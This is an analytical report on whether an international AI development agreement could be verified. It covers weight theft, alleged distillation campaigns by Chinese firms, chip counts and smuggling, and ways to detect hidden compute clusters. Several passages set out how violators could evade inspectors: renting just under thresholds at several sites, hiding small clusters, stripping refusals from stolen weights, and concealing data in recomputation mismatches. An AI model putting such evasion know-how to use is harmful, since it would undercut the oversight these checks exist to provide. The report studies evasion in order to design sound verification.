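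Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulating large developers, classifies the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If companies had to report such incidents, a year without reports would be better evidence that no weights had been stolen than it is now, though companies could still miss some thefts.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and often legitimate, as when a company uses its own large model to train a cheaper one. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

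In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They bought access through resellers that hide their customers' identities, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

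The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and has made it significantly faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

Some details in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use. These problems make it harder to tell how much the campaigns contributed to the original R1, but they do not disprove that the campaigns happened.

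Anthropic has given more exact numbers for its own models. In a June letter to a US Senate committee, it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. All these figures come from Anthropic, which says it is the victim.

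Reuters found evidence, independent of American accusations, that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use in China. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

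When American officials complained about distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

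The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Why inspectors would miss most distillation

Distillation takes very little computing compared with the original training. If each of the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai study was 2,000 tokens long, one pass of training on a model with 72 billion weights would take

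$$6 \times 72 \times 10^{9} \times 2.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about a thousandth of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in about ten minutes at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

Even training on the output of the largest alleged campaign might be allowed under the draft. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 151 billion tokens. Its Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its weights for each token (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Training that model on all the exchanges would take about $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, just below the draft's limit for post-training, but would need the inspectors' approval. Training on only the best tenth of the answers would not need approval.

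The developer of the original model is more likely than the inspectors to notice. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many requests one account can make. But at the campaign's peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would have averaged about 860 each. One of Anthropic's agents, working around the clock at the pace estimated earlier, makes about 1,080 decisions a day. A limit tight enough to stop the campaign would also affect ordinary customers who run agents.

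Companies can also try to identify their customers, but the Atlantic Council describes how easily customers can use corporate structures to get around this. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal because the American rules covered the parent companies but not the subsidiaries. The US agencies suggest a different defence, in which developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training.

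### What distillation leaves behind

Reuters describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a smaller model. It cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips, because somebody still has to train a competent model to start from and then run the result. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made by others.

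A distiller can also learn only from what the developer lets customers see. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders cannot query it, though a thief could still steal it. If a model refuses to write attack software, its refusals are poor training data for a student model meant to write it. A thief with the weights could remove much of the tendency to refuse and use the underlying skill. So distillation is probably a worse way than theft to get the capabilities that developers guard most carefully.

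Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that models built by distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A skill that is harmless with those safeguards could then reach a government or criminal group without them.

The scale of the campaigns is only weak evidence that Chinese companies do not have the American weights. A company with a stolen copy of Claude could ask it as many questions as it liked without running such a campaign. But a spy agency might keep a stolen model to itself, and a company short of chips might prefer to query Claude on Anthropic's hardware even if it had a copy.

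### Published weights and the gap to closed models

Anyone can download a model whose developer publishes the weights, so the security of that developer's laboratory no longer matters for that model. The important measure is how far the model trails the best closed models.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind the United States. Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, this is a rough guide to how far open models lag. Releasing the weights need not add much delay. Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and promised the weights for the following week.

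A single figure for the lag, in months, hides large differences between skills. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's newest model, Qwen4-Max, scored 75.7 on one coding test, against 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 48.5 against 59.6 on another. Whether Alibaba has caught up therefore depends on the test. Anyone designing an agreement to contain a particular danger, such as attacks on computer networks, would need to know the lag for the relevant skill.

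If open models trail by six months, even perfect security at the leading laboratories keeps a given level of capability out of general circulation for only about six months. Under a freeze on training, nobody could legally train a new open model to catch up, so the gap would last unless somebody distilled, stole or published one of the leading models.

### Chinese companies begin to withhold weights

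Observers have expected Beijing to restrict open models ever since DeepSeek released R1, but the releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, as well as security and controllability. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

Policy began to shift towards control in October, when China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face restrictions on their use abroad, according to Ding and Anderson's report on the draft for Bloomberg. In the same month, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

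On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max but kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. It promised smaller versions soon, but The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that the main model was not available to download. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping the weights closed, since it would not have to compete with others selling access to the same model.

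Other companies tried to make their models less dangerous rather than keep them secret. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stan reports that Alibaba also left out training data meant to improve attack skills. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this is cost-effective but not perfect, since no current method removes all the risk. Someone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the skills back in.

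One closed flagship model and a draft rule do not yet amount to a Chinese policy of secrecy, and the open models already released will remain available. But if other companies follow Alibaba, laboratory security will become more important, because more Chinese models could be obtained only by stealing them.

### How much better security would prevent

Better laboratory security works best against the theft of closed models, especially those a company has never released. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model or download its weights, so a thief has to break in, recruit an insider or find a careless partner. SL5 security would make all of these much harder, but RAND says it would take years to build.

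Even then, the risk adds up across laboratories. Suppose that ten developers have models worth stealing, and that each has a 5% chance of losing one in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft over $y$ years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10y}$$

or 40% in one year and 92% in five. If better security cut the yearly risk at each developer to 1%, the results would be 10% and 39%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the calculation shows why a long freeze needs much better security than a short one. Cutting the number of developers that hold such models from ten to two would help as much as the fivefold improvement in security.

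Better security only partly prevents distillation. A developer can screen customers, watch for suspicious patterns and hold back its most dangerous models, but it cannot sell answers to millions of people and keep all of those answers from its competitors. Security also cannot stop a developer from publishing its own model, so governments would have to forbid the publication of models above an agreed level. They would learn of a violation quickly, since anyone can see a published model, but other people would already have copies.

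## How scarce and how well counted AI chips are

Better security will not keep every model inside the laboratory. The argument that limits on AI compute and capability can still be enforced therefore depends on chips being hard to get and on inspectors knowing where almost all the existing ones are. Chips are scarce, but the public record of who holds them has large gaps.

### Who has the chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's count is about 20 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million in 2026, so both counts are already out of date and the total should pass 40 million around the end of the year.

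Most AI computing power is in the United States, but estimates from 2026 differ on the size of the American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and estimates of China's own production, finds that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. Mint cites a United Nations report from July that gives 75% and 15% for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, or five to one. Epoch AI had published the same split for May 2025, so the UN figures may describe the situation a year earlier. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the American lead at roughly 16 to one.

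Estimates of China's share differ partly because they count different chips as Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rent abroad, and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of 20 million. More than a million of these are rented, and without them China's share is 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. The date of an estimate probably matters too, because American companies buy much of Nvidia's output, which is growing far faster than China's supply. An estimate from late 2026 should therefore show a larger American lead than one from 2025.

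The Chinese numbers are the least reliable. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems in an opaque industry. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for its total and is confident only of the order of magnitude.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could therefore start with the purchasing records of these five American companies, which would account for most of the stock. The other 29% was still equivalent to nearly six million H100 chips.

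### Counting new chips at the factory

An AI chip combines one or more pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, called logic dies, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company mounts them side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers' quarterly use of TSMC's silicon wafers and packaging, and of HBM, in 2024 and 2025.

Inspectors could collect the actual figures and check one company's records against another's. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered eight million stacks for Blackwell and packagers reported only 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Diverting chips unnoticed would require several companies to falsify their records consistently. Building a secret factory for leading chips would be harder still, since only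 the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it knows its customers.

Export officials already use some of these checkpoints. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

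But parts can be diverted before they become chips. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had also stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, which a count of finished chips would have missed until Huawei assembled them. Inspectors would also have to count parts in warehouses.

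Memory also limits what China can make by itself. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's main chip factory, could produce tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which is 880,000 H100-equivalents or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. About 240,000 of the Ascend chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the total uses slower, more common memory, so inspectors who tracked only HBM would miss those chips.

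This shortage may not last. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. An agreement that started then would depend much more on inspecting Chinese factories than on watching a few suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

### Chips that have already gone astray

Tracking new chips does nothing about those already missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

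Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

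ChinaTalk's median is 452,000. Both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

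Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the documented total:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth arrived there.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies evading export controls, according to Mint.

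When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Another case of that size could change the estimates just as much.

Trade statistics also suggest large losses. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Enforcement can reduce this trade. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits.

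Scarcity can double the price of AI chips, which keeps out many companies and most criminals, but not a government. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, about 2,000 chips with a factory price of $50 million sold for $103 million. At that price, the 320 H100s that could add $10^{25}$ FLOP of training to a stolen model within a year would cost about $16 million.

If China joined an agreement, however, it could declare its smuggled chips, since selling them is legal there and many of the buyers are ordinary companies. The smuggling estimates measure how many chips the United States has lost track of, which is a guide to how many China could leave out of its declaration without contradicting American sales records. They don't measure how many chips the American government could hide among the millions in the United States.

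### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, mostly in Southeast Asia, and considers this the least certain part of its count. Rented chips are easier to track under an agreement than smuggled ones, because they sit in commercial data centres whose owners can report them. But the owners may not know what their customers are running. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. A thief could bring stolen weights to a data centre in the same way.

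American export rules have changed direction several times. The Biden administration restricted sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, relented in July, and opened the way for sales of the much faster H200 in January 2026. The terms in the Federal Register limit shipments to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese customers may use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its companies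 to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of computing power by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the amount as roughly 750 H100s. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the government will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

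These records would help future inspectors because they connect chips to buildings and customers. But the threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a thief could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites without triggering it. Each site would provide more than twice the 320 that worry a verifier after a theft. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that officials will decide licence applications case by case, so even large rentals may continue.

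### A small share of a large stock

Even if inspectors located 99% of the world's AI chips, that would not be enough, because what a violator can do depends on how many chips it has rather than its share of the world's total.

| Share located | Missing from a stock of 20 million | Missing from 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 40,000 |
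| 99.99% | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Inspectors could safely miss 16,000 H100s (0.08% of the smaller stock) if a violator trains from scratch, but only 320 (0.0016%) after a model theft. Each time the world's stock doubles, a search that finds the same share of chips misses twice as many.

Public counts are much less accurate than this. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's chips, which had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling into China. Inspectors should do far better, because they would have serial numbers and invoices instead of company earnings reports. But to notice 320 missing chips, they would need an error about 3,000 times smaller than Epoch's.

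One way to estimate a range for how many chips would be missing on the first day is to start with the smuggling estimates and vary the share that holders fail to declare. The shares in this table are assumptions.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 5% undeclared | 25% undeclared | All undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 14,500 | 72,500 | 290,000 |
| 660,000 | 33,000 | 165,000 | 660,000 |
| 1,600,000 | 80,000 | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |

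The scenario in the last column is unlikely because companies already use these chips for their business. To hide them all, a government would have to take about a third of the country's computing power from its own industry, and thousands of employees would notice. A plausible range is therefore about 15,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. It could be higher by the time an agreement starts, since smuggling did not end in 2025.

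Even 15,000 chips is nearly enough to train a leading model from scratch within a year, and it is 47 times the number that matters after a theft. But not all of these chips could be used as one cluster. They may be of different types and spread among many owners, and whoever gathers them needs a building that has enough power and stays undetected. Chips also break, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, so a hidden stock without spare parts should shrink over the years. ChinaTalk's own estimate does not subtract chips that have burned out.

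Counting in H100-equivalents also understates how many copies of a stolen model the missing chips could run. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough H20s for 14,000 groups of 107, a size the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year for AI work, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards fall just under the limits in the export rules, so an agreement that copied those limits would not count them.

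### Getting more out of the same chips

Suppose a violator keeps $N$ chips hidden and never gets another one. If better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years the hidden chips can do what would have taken

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \times g^{t}$$

chips at the start. Estimates of $g$ vary enormously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at catching up directly, by finding later models that matched an earlier leading model with less computing. The reductions run from 2-fold to 400-fold a year with a median of about 10, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The table applies these rates to 15,000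 hidden chips. The rows for 16 and 60 are illustrative values from within that wide range.

| Gain per year | Gain over three years | 15,000 chips become equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 405,000 |
| 6× | 216× | 3.2 million |
| 10× | 1,000× | 15 million |
| 16× | 4,096× | 61 million |
| 60× | 216,000× | 3.2 billion |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Studies of training methods are designed to isolate how much computing a better method saves. Comparisons of two finished models also include the effects of every other advantage the later model had, including cleaner data and training on a stronger model's answers. These comparisons also tend to feature developers who did unusually well. High rates of catching up are plausible for a year or so, while a follower adopts methods that others have already worked out. They cannot continue once the follower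 has caught up, so the last rows of the table are not realistic forecasts for a long freeze.

Efficiency gains also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold over a decade at the scale of leading models, or 2.25-fold a year. Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain. For very small runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. A hidden cluster would work at a much larger scale than that, since sixteen H100s perform $10^{16}$ operations in under a second, but it would still be smaller than leading companies' clusters.

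The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the switch to the transformer architecture. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Every current developer already uses both, so a violator cannot gain from them again. Future progress may depend on a few discoveries of similar importance, which makes a steady threefold gain a poor guide to any particular three years. An agreement that restricted research would also make such discoveries rarer.

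Distillation also helps developers do more with scarce chips. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A violator who has stolen a model's weights gains less from such methods, because the compute-intensive training is already done.

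Still, even a threefold yearly gain quickly makes a fixed chip threshold obsolete. The MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 0.6, less than one chip, over three years to keep the same protection against new training. The reduction to 8 that Scher and colleagues consider would offset less than eight months of progress.

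## Detecting hidden clusters that run or fine-tune stolen models

A thief can use a stolen model in a declared data centre, which inspectors already visit, or on an undeclared cluster of chips that nobody has counted. Inspectors know where the declared chips are and only have to work out how they are being used, but they have to find an undeclared cluster before they can inspect it.

### Watching declared chips

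Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could establish compliance by itself if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log what they run, devices that tap the network traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The proposal draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews rather than tests. Some of the chip features are already common, but as of 2025 engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the other technologies. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could probably get around the technical layers until that work is done.

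Training needs faster links between groups of chips than inference does, because the groups usually work on different examples and then combine their corrections to the weights. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 2.1 terabytes. A group that only runs the model receives and sends text, at about four bytes per token.

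Limits on bandwidth exploit this difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, judges that engineers could securely limit links to 100 kilobits per second with a year's preparation. If that were the limit for a whole group, it could send about 3,000 tokens of text per second, but a full set of corrections would take

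$$\frac{2.1 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{5}\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5.3\ \text{years}$$

Compression can shorten each exchange. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a real training run over the internet that compressed its corrections 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. With that much compression, each exchange would still take 13 days, far too slow for ordinary training.

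Someone who already has a good model may not need the outside link. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s can reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on their own in nine days. Bandwidth limits therefore work much better against pre-training a new model than against post-training a stolen one. They still make it harder to bring the stolen model in, since copying 1.05 terabytes over such a link would take 2.7 years and the thief would instead have to carry a drive past the inspectors' cameras.

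Power measurements may also help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to compute and pause together, whereas power use during inference follows user demand. *Mechanisms to Verify* says this method would probably be difficult to use against a state that is trying to cheat, but it might work if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn the power pattern of each kind of work.

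Inspectors can also use power meters for accounting. They estimate how much work the site did in total, subtract the work the operator declared, and check that the remainder is too small for a violation. In 30 days, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform

$$10{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of this compute to rule out a post-training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP. A 1% error would be enough to hide two such runs every month.

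To check the declared work itself, they can repeat a random sample of it on computers that both sides trust. If a share $f$ of the operator's records is false and inspectors repeat $k$ of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 0.4% of the records are false, inspectors have a 33% chance of finding at least one false record by checking 100, and a 98% chance by checking 1,000. But rounding can make the same model give slightly different results for the same input, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. If one honest record in a thousand exceeds the tolerance, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A tolerance that is too generous lets an operator hide information in the mismatches. According to the Alignment Forum post, this method is probably feasible within a year, but it is unclear whether inspectors could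 keep hidden messages below 1% of the traffic. The post concludes that nobody yet knows whether governments could quickly add reliable checks on inference to existing data centres.

### Telling a stolen model from a permitted one

Bandwidth and power use reveal little about which model the chips are running. A stolen model and a permitted one of the same design do the same kinds of calculation, use similar amounts of power and exchange similar amounts of data.

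Recomputation helps more, because the operator has to declare a weights file and inspectors can confirm that this file produced the recorded answers. They can then check the file against a list of permitted models. Any model missing from the list would be suspicious, so inspectors would not need to recognise every stolen model. However, operators would have to register each version they fine-tuned, and a thief could try to register a stolen model as their own work.

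Inspectors could check whether a suspicious file came from a stolen model by comparing its weights with the victim's. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a stolen copy should still resemble the original. But the victim would have to bring its weights to a computer that the suspected thief also trusts, and that computer would become another target for theft.

Chips could do part of this comparison without showing anyone the weights. Nvidia's "Confidential Computing" feature can create a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against the most capable states.

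### Satellite images and power records

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts who look for data centres from space rely on cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. All three get smaller as the number of chips falls. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of power and cooling with Scher and colleagues' judgment of how useful each method is for checking other countries.

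| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very useful | Very useful | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very useful | Very useful | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Unclear |
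| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Not useful | Not useful | Probably very hard below this size |

The last column gives judgments from the MIRI paper, not measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten report one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found all the sites above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. But the 320 H100s that could add $10^{25}$ FLOP to a stolen model within a year would use only about 0.3 megawatts, less than any of the sites the classifier missed.

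These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify* says a state could likely hide clusters of 5,000 chips, each cluster drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

Public searches have found only part of the world's hardware. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers about 15% of the 20.2 million chips in its count. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch AI concentrated on large sites and expects to miss some obscure ones, many of them below 100 megawatts. Even a perfect analysis of a building might not reveal who uses the chips.

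Thermal images can show whether a site is active. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution image showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mining company's data centre in Texas. SatVu sells such images and already knew where the site was, so this demonstration doesn't show how often the method would find a hidden site.

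Electricity companies can look for customers whose demand stays high all day and night. Few customers fit that pattern at 10 megawatts, but a data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts resembles millions of mid-sized commercial customers. If a search of a million such customers wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters to check that none has secretly been turned into a data centre, but a thief with a few hundred chips wouldn't need a site with that much power.

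Some people have suggested that states could hide data centres under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that if an underwater data centre held 100,000 H100-equivalents, a current faster than about 0.17 metres per second would make the rise in surface temperature indistinguishable from natural variation. Microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, probably inside the suspected country's territorial waters, and might not be able to distinguish it from a wind farm.

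Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. The chips would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to build underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Someone with a few hundred chips has even less reason to build under water.

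### Suppliers, insiders and inspections

Even small clusters leave supply-chain records. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for checking on other countries at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, where satellites and power monitoring no longer help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't show which building they are in, and the 4.5 million chips with no known owner are of greatest interest.

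Software updates could make chips report their location, but the owner of a hidden cluster could refuse to install them. Scher and colleagues expect location reporting to work mainly against private groups. They also suggest monitoring chip repair businesses, because owners of smuggled chips have to get them fixed.

Whistleblowers are useful against any site that many people know about. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 100 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 39%. If only the three people who look after a couple of servers in a locked room know, the chance is 1.5%. Stealing the weights therefore also lowers the chance that an insider will expose the work, because a thief needs fewer insiders than someone who trains a model from scratch.

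MIRI researchers disagree about how well whistleblowing works against states. Scher and colleagues rate it very useful for international verification at every cluster size, partly because they expect an agreement to happen only if many people are worried about AI. Rahman rates it high against private groups but low against states, since one country's programme cannot easily reach or protect people working for another government.

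Challenge inspections can settle whether a suspected site holds a hidden cluster, but they are a poor way to find sites. Rahman cites a precedent of 18 inspections a year between the United States and Russia at nuclear facilities. Those inspectors mostly visited declared bases. If they had to pick at random from 10,000 buildings that might contain a hidden cluster, 18 visits a year would give them a 0.18% chance of reaching the right one.

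### Training spread over small sites

A violator can also divide a training run among many small sites that exchange compressed updates over the internet. Rahman simulated this for a developer with up to two years to finish the run, using only sites below the MIRI draft's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, $31 million for $10^{25}$ (using 34 sites) and $3.8 billion for $10^{26}$.

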